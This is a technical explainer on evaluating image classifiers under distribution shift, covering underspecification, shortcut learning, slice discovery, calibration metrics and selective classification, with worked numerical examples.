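The methods work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies used most, and on the close imitation of ImageNet. They do badly on Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, and worst on the last three datasets, where the test images come from a group that does not fit a spurious correlation. A hospital that used COTT to choose among the 30 classifiers tested on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, would tend to pick one of the least accurate for that group.

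Classifiers trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, because most blond people in the training images are women. A method that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct answers. Comparing classifiers is also unlikely to help if they have all learned the same correlation, since they will agree on the wrong answer.

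Yu and colleagues checked whether the problem came only from testing on a small part of the data. They repeated the prediction separately for each of the seven classes in PACS, which are also groups within the data but lack a strong spurious correlation. The rank correlation, averaged over five methods, was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every class.

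## How can a classifier's failures be found and described?

Methods that use only unlabelled images gave little warning of errors on groups such as blond men, so finding such failures requires a direct search. Test accuracy is a poor guide to where to search, because classifiers with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs, even when trained with the same code on the same data.

### Equal scores, different failures

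In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters among other things. They tested the copies on the most severe level of several corruptions and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual places and positions.

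| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varies more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. This implies that 95% of them score between roughly 15% and 24% on pixelated images. Neither accuracy on ordinary images nor success on another corruption showed which copies would do well on pixelated ones.

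This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Those lines cover classifiers from weak to strong, whereas these 50 copies all have the same ordinary accuracy, so they differ only in their scatter around the line.

Overall accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varies between copies, but two copies disagree on an average of 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Part of the increase comes from lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because two copies that are both wrong can still give different answers.

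D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in a system that detects eye disease in retina scans. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the last training stage. Accuracy varied more across versions on scans from a camera type missing from the training data. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

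D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a conflict built into the training data. Surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. Because a classifier needs those marks to reach the highest possible accuracy on such photographs, every well-trained classifier will use them. With underspecification, the data leave open which features the classifier uses, so its failures may change each time the developer retrains it, and an analysis of one version may not apply to the next.

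### Why training favours shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that lets a classifier get its training examples right without learning what the developer intended, such as grass in photographs of cows. The earlier two-feature example showed that using such a feature raises accuracy on familiar data when the intended feature is only partly informative. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, wanted to know why classifiers use the background even when shape alone settles the answer. They studied linear classifiers with the score

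$$h(x) = w_{\text{inv}} \cdot x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}\, x_{\text{sp}} + b$$

Here $x_{\text{inv}}$ describes the shape and $x_{\text{sp}}$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier predicts "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. In the training data, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two mechanisms that lead the classifier to give the background a weight.

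They call the first geometric skew. Given enough time, training approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Fitting more examples by shape takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more awkward cases. It is therefore cheaper to let the background handle the majority and to use shape only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass. If $r$ is the size of the shape weights needed for this minority, divided by the size needed for all the examples, then

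$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With $r = 0.04$, the background's weight is at least 0.6. If a cow on grass has a score of 1, moving it to sand would lower its score by at least 1.2, and the classifier would label it a camel. With $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11, and the same cow would still score at least 0.78 on sand.

Statistical skew can occur even if the final classifier would not use the background. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so the first steps raise the background weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of examples whose background fits their label. This factor is 0.8 for $p = 0.9$ and zero for $p = 0.5$. As the classifier improves, its losses and gradients shrink, so later steps do little to reverse the early increase. The background's influence relative to shape fades only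 about as fast as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so extending training from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ only halves it.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with an added mark that matched the label and one with a mark that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the mark. This held for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

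Nagarajan and colleagues' proofs cover only linear classifiers on simple tasks, and they expect real networks to fail in other ways too. One of their experiments suggests that people cannot always guess the shortcut. They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal, yet accuracy fell by more than 20 points when every test image was greenish. They traced the failure to a subtle correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

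### Accuracy on the worst labelled group

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to label the suspected feature and compare accuracy on examples with and without it. Researchers must first decide which features to suspect. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviews how they decide and finds that few use a formal causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it will not hold for new data, a person would not use it, or using it is harmful.

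These tests can give different results. Bell and Wang describe an X-ray classifier that predicted pneumonia partly from a metal token technicians place beside the patient. The token is irrelevant to the disease in every hospital, but relying on it would lower accuracy only in a hospital where technicians position it differently.

Once the groups have labels, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy:

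$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x) = y \mid x \in g\big)$$

The four groups in Waterbirds are the combinations of bird type (land or water) and background (land or water). *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses this measure because average accuracy depends mostly on the large groups.

However, chance alone can lower the minimum. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on every group, and each group has 50 test images. With ten groups, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 83%, and with 100 groups about 78%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same point about many small groups and proposes reporting accuracy on the three worst groups instead.

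A labelled group can also contain differences that its label doesn't capture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the smallest Waterbirds groups without changing the group labels. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most training methods.

An evaluation does not have to name groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data and estimates the highest average loss among them. In the opening section's example of a classifier that is perfect on nine tenths of its inputs and wrong on 40% of the rest, the worst error rate is 40% for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20% for $\alpha = 0.2$. The method can find the difficult tenth only if the recorded attributes, such as age or camera type,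 separate it from the rest. The attributes must also be coarser than the image, or the worst subpopulation will just be the list of errors.

### Designed changes to inputs

Group labels show where accuracy is low, but two groups can differ in many ways at once. Cows photographed on sand may also be thinner or farther from the camera. A more direct test of a suspected cause is to change one thing about an input and see whether the answer changes. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations. For $n$ inputs and a change $T$ that should not matter, the failure rate is

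$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(T(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\}$$

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2020 for language software, is the best-known collection of such tests. Some of its tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error to a film review or replacing a place name in it. Others make a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "I hated the ending" should not make the classifier rate a review as more positive. CheckList also includes very simple cases with known answers. Hesse and colleagues' object-focus measure applies a similar idea to images by exchanging backgrounds.

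Tests of the first kind need no correct labels, so they are easy to run on large collections. However, a classifier passes whenever it gives the same wrong answer twice. Editing can also make an input look unnatural, and that may be why the answer changes. Finally, someone has to think of each change in advance, which would have been difficult for the tinted cats and dogs.

### Letting an algorithm find the slices

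Slice discovery methods search a labelled data set for groups of similar inputs on which a trained classifier makes many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps.

First, the program turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, which also places phrases in the same space.

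Next, it sorts the images into slices. It assumes that every slice $S_j$ has a typical region in the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of answers from the classifier. It then looks for the slices that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

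where $z_i$ is the image's embedding, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's answer. A large $\gamma$ favours slices whose members share the same kind of error, and a small one favours slices whose members look alike. For example, a bird detector might report birds in many photographs of empty sky. Those images have similar embeddings, the same correct label ("no bird") and the same wrong answer ("bird"), so they tend to end up together.

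Finally, Domino describes each slice with a phrase. It averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, which leaves whatever distinguishes these images from others with the same label. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches this difference. For the bird detector, the phrase might be "sky".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice was failing. The slice was rare in the training data, broke a correlation, or had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was correct for 35% of the rare slices and 41% of the slices that broke a correlation. A much simpler baseline, which grouped images by correct label and predicted label, found the slices that broke a correlation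 more accurately than Domino did.

Domino's performance also depends on the embedding. With trained classifiers on photographs, it did nearly 15 points worse when it used the classifier's own internal representation instead of CLIP's. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason, which is that training tends to make a network discard details that don't help with its task, such as small differences in how a scanner formed the image. If those details cause errors, clustering the network's representation may never reveal them. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, the disadvantage was much smaller for correlation slices, where the classifier has to represent the misleading feature to use it.

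### How well do the discovered slices match real failures?

Later studies have had mixed results. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four data sets with known failing groups, such as land birds over water and cats outdoors. The tested networks first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derive the class from those predictions.

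In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known group. The second is the percentage for the whole slice. Both are averages over the known groups, each matched with the discovered slice that fits it best.

| Method | How it forms slices | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Similarity only | 11 / 3 | 17 / 13 | 21 / 16 | 5 / 8 |
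| Spotlight | Dense regions with high loss | 5 / 4 | 0 / 9 | 20 / 10 | 5 / 1 |
| GEORGE | Clusters within each class | 22 / 13 | 49 / 17 | 83 / 69 | 17 / 9 |
| HiBug2 | Combinations of generated attributes | 20 / 25 | 55 / 51 | 60 / 49 | 50 / 56 |
| Domino | Similar images with similar errors | 72 / 17 | 63 / 45 | 70 / 51 | 44 / 20 |
| CB-SLICE | Similar concept predictions among errors | 78 / 70 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 76 | 95 / 90 |

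Domino's result on Waterbirds looks good or bad depending on the measure. Most of the ten images most typical of its slice belong to the known slice it is matched to, but about five sixths of all the images in it do not. Most studies report only the score for the most typical images. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), this is because discovered slices can split or merge the known ones, so the share of failures a method has found depends on how one matches them. Readers can therefore learn little from published scores about how many failures a method missed.

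CB-SLICE, Konforti and colleagues' own method, had a considerable advantage because a person had already put the backgrounds, hair colour and other attributes that define the failing groups on the concept lists. It can still combine these features in unexpected ways. In MNIST-Sum, where the network adds two handwritten digits, it showed that the network often classified a 3 on the right as a 2. On Waterbirds, it linked some land birds' misclassification to a wrong prediction of "medium size", and about 94% of the images with that label in the data show water birds. Background alone could not fully explain these errors, since the network correctly classified about 80% of the land birds over water.

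*HiBug2* (2025) also starts from attributes, but it generates them automatically. It argues for starting from attributes on the grounds that clustering first and describing the clusters afterwards often produces slices with no clear common theme.

Even a slice with a clear theme can mislead. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then tested each description on more images that matched it, and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object in general. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time for slices from Domino, 49% for slices from another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random sets of errors. Only Domino was significantly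 better than the random sets.

Students' descriptions of a slice were no more likely to be correct when most of its images fitted them, probably because the methods that find slices select for errors. If a detector misses 20 of 200 giraffes behind fences, a slice made up of those 20 images can lead people to blame the fences, although the detector handles 90% of such photographs. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices. The study is small and used everyday objects, so specialists who know their data might do better. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that automatic search exposed performance gaps on chest X-rays in both artificial and real settings.

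### Do two classifiers fail on the same inputs?

A hospital might add a second classifier to catch the first one's mistakes. This helps only if the two fail on different images, and their accuracies do not show whether they do. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in another paper called *Beyond accuracy*, measure the overlap in errors with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

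Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. Suppose each classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 10 images, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If they are both wrong on 60, then both are right on 860, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.92 and $\kappa$ is 0.56. The second classifier is then right on 40 of the 100 images the first gets wrong, compared with about 90 if $\kappa$ were zero.

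Estimating kappa precisely takes a lot of data. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated that confidence intervals still span about 0.2 with 400 inputs, which is roughly as large as the difference between people and machines that Geirhos and colleagues had reported.

### Following each image through a disturbance

The same comparison works for a single classifier's predictions before and after an image is altered. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, pair the prediction for each clean image with the prediction for its altered copy and sort each image into one of five states.

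| State | Clean image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | Correct | Correct |
| Harmful flip | Correct | Wrong |
| Correction | Wrong | Correct |
| Persistent error | Wrong | Same wrong answer |
| Changed error | Wrong | Different wrong answer |

A disturbance lowers accuracy by the share of images it flips from right to wrong minus the share it flips from wrong to right. If it flips 60 of 1,000 images to wrong and 40 to right, accuracy drops by only 2 percentage points, although 100 outcomes changed.

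Even the five counts can leave out important information, such as which altered image came from which clean one. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of the same class and a system that accepts an answer only if its probability is at least 0.8. The correct class has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 on the clean images, and 0.6 and 0.2 on the altered ones. There are only two classes, so when the correct class has a probability of 0.2, the system accepts the wrong one at 0.8. Without the links between images, the one that started at 0.9 could have fallen to either 0.6 or 0.2.

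| History | Image that started at 0.9 | Image that started at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Falls to 0.6: still correct, no longer accepted | Falls to 0.2: from an unaccepted correct answer to an accepted error |
| Second | Falls to 0.2: from an accepted correct answer to an accepted error | Stays at 0.6: correct but unaccepted both times |

Both histories contain one retained correct answer and one harmful flip, and both end with one accepted error. Only in the second did the disturbance turn an accepted correct answer into an accepted error. In the first, the system stopped accepting an answer that was still correct. The totals alone don't distinguish the two histories.

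Wei and colleagues proved that, for lost acceptances, the full five-state counts do not narrow the range of possible values beyond what is known from the number of images of each class that were correct both times. For accepted answers that became accepted errors, the five counts narrowed the range in 195 of the 450 cases they examined, but often not to a single value. Keeping the record for each image avoids this problem and takes little extra effort.

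Linked records can also show which images are worth a laborious test. Wei and colleagues tried to predict which images a classifier would get wrong after someone photographed them from a screen or a print. For each image that a classifier got right, they averaged the probability it gave the correct class over 18 artificial corruptions, and treated the images with the lowest averages as the riskiest. The table gives the share of all failures under mild conditions that came from the riskiest 20% of images, averaged over 44 classifiers.

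| Ranking | Photographed from a screen | Photographed from a print |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability under corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Average probability under geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |

The corruption ranking finds more failures than confidence alone, but it needs 18 predictions per image beyond the original one, while confidence needs none. The averages it uses contain information specific to each image. When Wei and colleagues swapped them among images of the same class, the AUROC (the chance that the score ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success) fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens. For the most extreme print conditions, even the ranking with each image's own averages was little better than guessing, at 0.51. All the results come from a single pool of images in 200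 classes, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

### Chance findings and missing slices

A search through many slices will find some that look bad by chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard calculation: with 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A slice discovery program may examine thousands of slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that the risk of false alarms is greatest in small samples, where most slices contain few examples.

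One remedy is to search for slices in one part of the data and test them in another. *SubROC* (2025) does this, and compares each candidate slice with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance. It then applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. Stricter corrections also miss more real problems. For a slice of 100 images and an overall accuracy of 90%, a single test at the 5% level detects a shortfall of about 5 points. If the evaluator allows for 20 slices by dividing the 5% among them, the shortfall must reach about 8 points, and for 1,000 slices about 12. The slices flagged by the test will also tend to look worse than they are, because chance errors made them more likely to be selected, so their error rates need to be measured again on new data.

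D'Amour and colleagues met this difficulty when they compared ten skin-disease classifiers that differed only in the random start of their final training. For patients with two of the skin types, accuracy varied more across the classifiers than it did overall. Random shuffling of the skin types showed that chance could easily explain the result for one of them (437 images) but was a less likely explanation for the other (798 images, $p = 0.03$). But they had tested four skin types, and four independent tests would produce at least one result this extreme by chance about 11% of the time. One skin type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable estimate.

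No correction helps with a slice that is missing from the data. If one input in 1,000 belongs to a group, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 inputs, and even then there may be only two or three examples, which no clustering method would recognise as a group. Collecting more data from the same source won't help if the group never appears there, as with images from a camera the hospital has yet to buy. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could create "a false sense of security", and want developers to keep testing on accurately labelled, representative data as well.

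## Does a classifier's confidence show when it is wrong?

Low confidence can reveal errors that a search for failing slices has missed. Two separate properties of the confidence score matter here. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. It ranks well if it gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

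A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. Suppose classifiers E and F each label 800 of 1,000 images correctly. E gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, so it is perfectly calibrated, and a user can expect 200 errors but cannot tell from the confidence which answers are wrong. F gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.91. Flagging answers below 0.95 would catch all 200 errors, but F's confidence scores imply that there are only 26.

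Ranking matters most when low-confidence answers go to a human checker. Calibration matters when someone uses the confidence value itself, as when a doctor weighs a 70% chance of a tumour against the risks of a biopsy.

### Measuring calibration

A single answer can't show whether a classifier is calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that one answer with confidence 0.7 always misses by 0.3 or 0.7, since it is either right or wrong. Ten such answers are perfectly calibrated if seven are right. If $s(x)$ is the confidence score, perfect calibration requires

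$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(X) = Y \mid s(X) = t\big) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

Networks rarely give exactly the same confidence twice. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ of similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j) - \mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_j)$ is the share of answers in bin $B_j$ that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_j)$ is the average confidence of all answers in that bin. E's calibration error is 0. With twenty bins of equal width, F's error is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.91 = 0.190$. With ten bins, all of F's answers fall into one bin and the error is $|0.8 - 0.974| = 0.174$.

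The choice of bins can also hide miscalibration completely. Suppose half of a classifier's answers have confidence 0.61 and are right 69% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.69 and are right 61% of the time. With twenty bins, the calibration error is 0.08. With ten bins, both halves share a bin, the differences cancel, and the error is zero.

Chance has the opposite effect and raises ECE. If a bin holds 100 answers with confidence 0.7 from a perfectly calibrated classifier, the share of right answers will differ from 70% by an average of 3.7 percentage points. With 10,000 answers, the average difference falls to 0.4 points. Lane warns that ECE therefore tends to fall as the test set grows, which makes results from different datasets hard to compare. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), this bias also depends on a network's accuracy, and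 the choice of ECE variant can change how networks rank.

Better binning cannot fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state that no estimator of calibration error works for all classifiers and all data. For example, a classifier might give answers with confidence close to 0.5. If each answer is right or wrong at random, the classifier is calibrated. If instead every exact confidence value is either always right or always wrong, the true calibration gap is 0.5 everywhere. A test set in which each value occurs only once looks the same in both cases, however large it is. The squared gap is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so any estimate of it must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

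Real classifiers are unlikely to behave so erratically. Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

$$\mathrm{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(y_{(i)} - s_{(i)}\big)\big(y_{(i+1)} - s_{(i+1)}\big)$$

Here $y_{(i)}$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer in the sorted list is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a calibrated classifier, the positive and negative products cancel on average. If the classifier is overconfident by 0.1 around some confidence level, both factors average −0.1 there and the product averages 0.01, the squared gap. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls well short only if the gap changes sharply between neighbouring confidence values. But the guarantee for a finite test set is loose. With 10,000 answers, the estimate is within about 0.03 of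 its expected value 95% of the time, and a squared gap of 0.03 is a gap of about 17 percentage points.

None of these refinements would distinguish E from a classifier that is both calibrated and good at ranking, because E is calibrated. Lane lists this limitation among the defects of ECE, but it follows from the definition of calibration. The Brier score, the average squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, depends on both calibration and ranking but cannot separate them. Applied to confidence and correctness, it is 0.160 for E and 0.166 for F, although F's confidence identifies every error and E's identifies none.

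### Calibration on shifted inputs

After training, developers often correct miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a constant $T$ before softmax. This changes the classifier's confidence but never its answer. With $T = 2$, the earlier scores of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse give "cat" a confidence of 0.63 instead of 0.84. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled familiar images, so it may not suit shifted ones.

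Early studies found that neural networks were overconfident, and that shifts in the data made this worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it, 95 of which were artificial corruptions. The newer networks were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

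On ImageNet-V2, the close imitation of the original test set, calibration error rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older networks and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues attribute the fall to two errors that partly cancel: the newer networks' confidence was too low before the shift, and a shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence.

This also explains why recalibration can make confidence less reliable on corrupted images. Suppose a network is right on 86% of familiar images with an average confidence of 77%. In fog, its accuracy falls to 70% and its confidence to 68%, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. Temperature scaling closes the gap on familiar images by raising confidence, but this also raises confidence in fog, perhaps to 77%, which is 7 points above accuracy. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased EVA's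 calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two most severe levels of corruption.

The newer networks lost this advantage when Hekler and colleagues retrained them on photographs of skin lesions. As in older studies, the networks' calibration error then rose along with their classification error when the images were corrupted. The researchers conclude that the earlier pattern came from extensive training on similar images, not from the design of the networks.

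A larger study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), covered 420 models trained for eight tasks and concentrated on natural shifts, such as a new mammography scanner or a different staining method for tissue samples. For single models, the most effective correction was to add images of unknown classes to the familiar images used for recalibration. The added images were photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images, and they helped even when the task was to read X-rays. Ordinary temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a method designed for shifts.

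This is probably because images with no right answer raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. Lower confidence improves calibration where accuracy has dropped but worsens it elsewhere. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Averaging the probabilities of three models improved both, but adding texture images then often made calibration worse. For these ensembles under shift, recalibrating each model on familiar images before averaging worked best.

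### Letting the classifier decline

Selective classification puts the ranking to use. The classifier answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise declines. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge \tau\} \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge \tau\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge \tau\}}$$

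where $\ell_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

Take ten predictions with two errors. Accuracy is 80% wherever the errors fall in the confidence ranking, but the curves can be very different.

| Coverage | Selective risk, errors at lowest confidence | Selective risk, errors at highest confidence |
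|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

In the first case, the owner can accept eight answers with no errors. In the second, declining to answer makes the remaining answers less reliable.

Selective risk excludes the inputs that the classifier declines, but someone still has to classify them. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) assigns the declined images to a radiologist and does not count them as correctly classified. A hospital with few radiologists may have to accept a higher selective risk to keep coverage high.

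### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare confidence scores in general, without a particular threshold in mind, usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If $R(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc$$

For a finite list, this is roughly the average of the selective risks after accepting one answer, two answers and so on. Lower is better, and the value is 0.03 for the first case above and 0.49 for the second.

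Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to errors at the highest confidence. An error in position $t$ of the ranking raises the selective risk at every later step, by $1/k$ when the classifier has accepted $k$ answers. Its total contribution is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

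In a list of ten, an error in first place adds 0.293, one in fifth place adds 0.085, and one in last place adds 0.010. One unlucky error at the top can therefore outweigh several in the middle.

Their replacement uses generalized risk, the share of all inputs that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong. This is $c\,R(c)$, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 c\,R(c)\,dc = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

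Here $a$ is accuracy, and AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. AUGRC is the rate of undetected errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. It always falls when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. For the two cases with ten predictions, AUGRC is 0.02 and 0.18.

Classifiers G and H, which also make ten predictions each, show how the two areas can disagree.

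| | Classifier G | Classifier H |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors (1 = most confident) | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Selective risk at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 20% | 40% |

H is less accurate and ranks its errors less well, yet it has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues regard this as a defect of AURC, and they are right for general comparisons. But someone who plans to accept only the three most confident answers would do better with H, even though AUGRC ranks it lower. When the application rules out some levels of coverage, Traub and colleagues suggest limiting the area to the relevant part of the curve.

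Replacing AURC with AUGRC to rank 13 confidence scores changed the top three on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, a score from a network with an additional output for declining to answer rose from eighth place to third. AURC had ranked it below a score from a network that was less accurate and separated right from wrong answers less well. This happened because the better network made a handful of its 446 errors with very high confidence, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC can therefore penalise a classifier for mistakes in the test labels.

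Changes in rank can make small differences look large. On CIFAR-10, the 13 scores had AUGRC values between 0.0041 and 0.0056, so the best and worst differed by an average of 1.5 undetected errors per 1,000 images.

AUGRC also depends on how a program turns a finite list into an area, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that this can change a comparison. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives the values above, while adding up the risk after each accepted answer would raise G's by 0.010 and H's by 0.015. If two confidence scores belong to the same classifier, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC must rank them exactly as AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, therefore does not treat AUGRC as independent confirmation of an AUROC result. In one of its comparisons, one score did better over the whole curve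 and the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point, although the data could not establish which was better.

### What separates a real classifier from the ideal

A classifier with accuracy $a$ cannot do better than to put all its errors last, as in the first case with ten predictions. Its accuracy at coverage $c$ is then 1 up to $c = a$, and $a/c$ beyond that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from this ideal the selective classification gap. They derive an upper limit on it with five terms:

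- ambiguity in the inputs themselves, which no classifier could resolve;
- a network too simple to learn the best possible rule;
- confidence scores that put inputs in the wrong order;
- chance variation in a finite test set;
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

The terms can overlap, so they do not divide the gap into exact shares. For example, a larger network may both learn a better rule and order its answers better.

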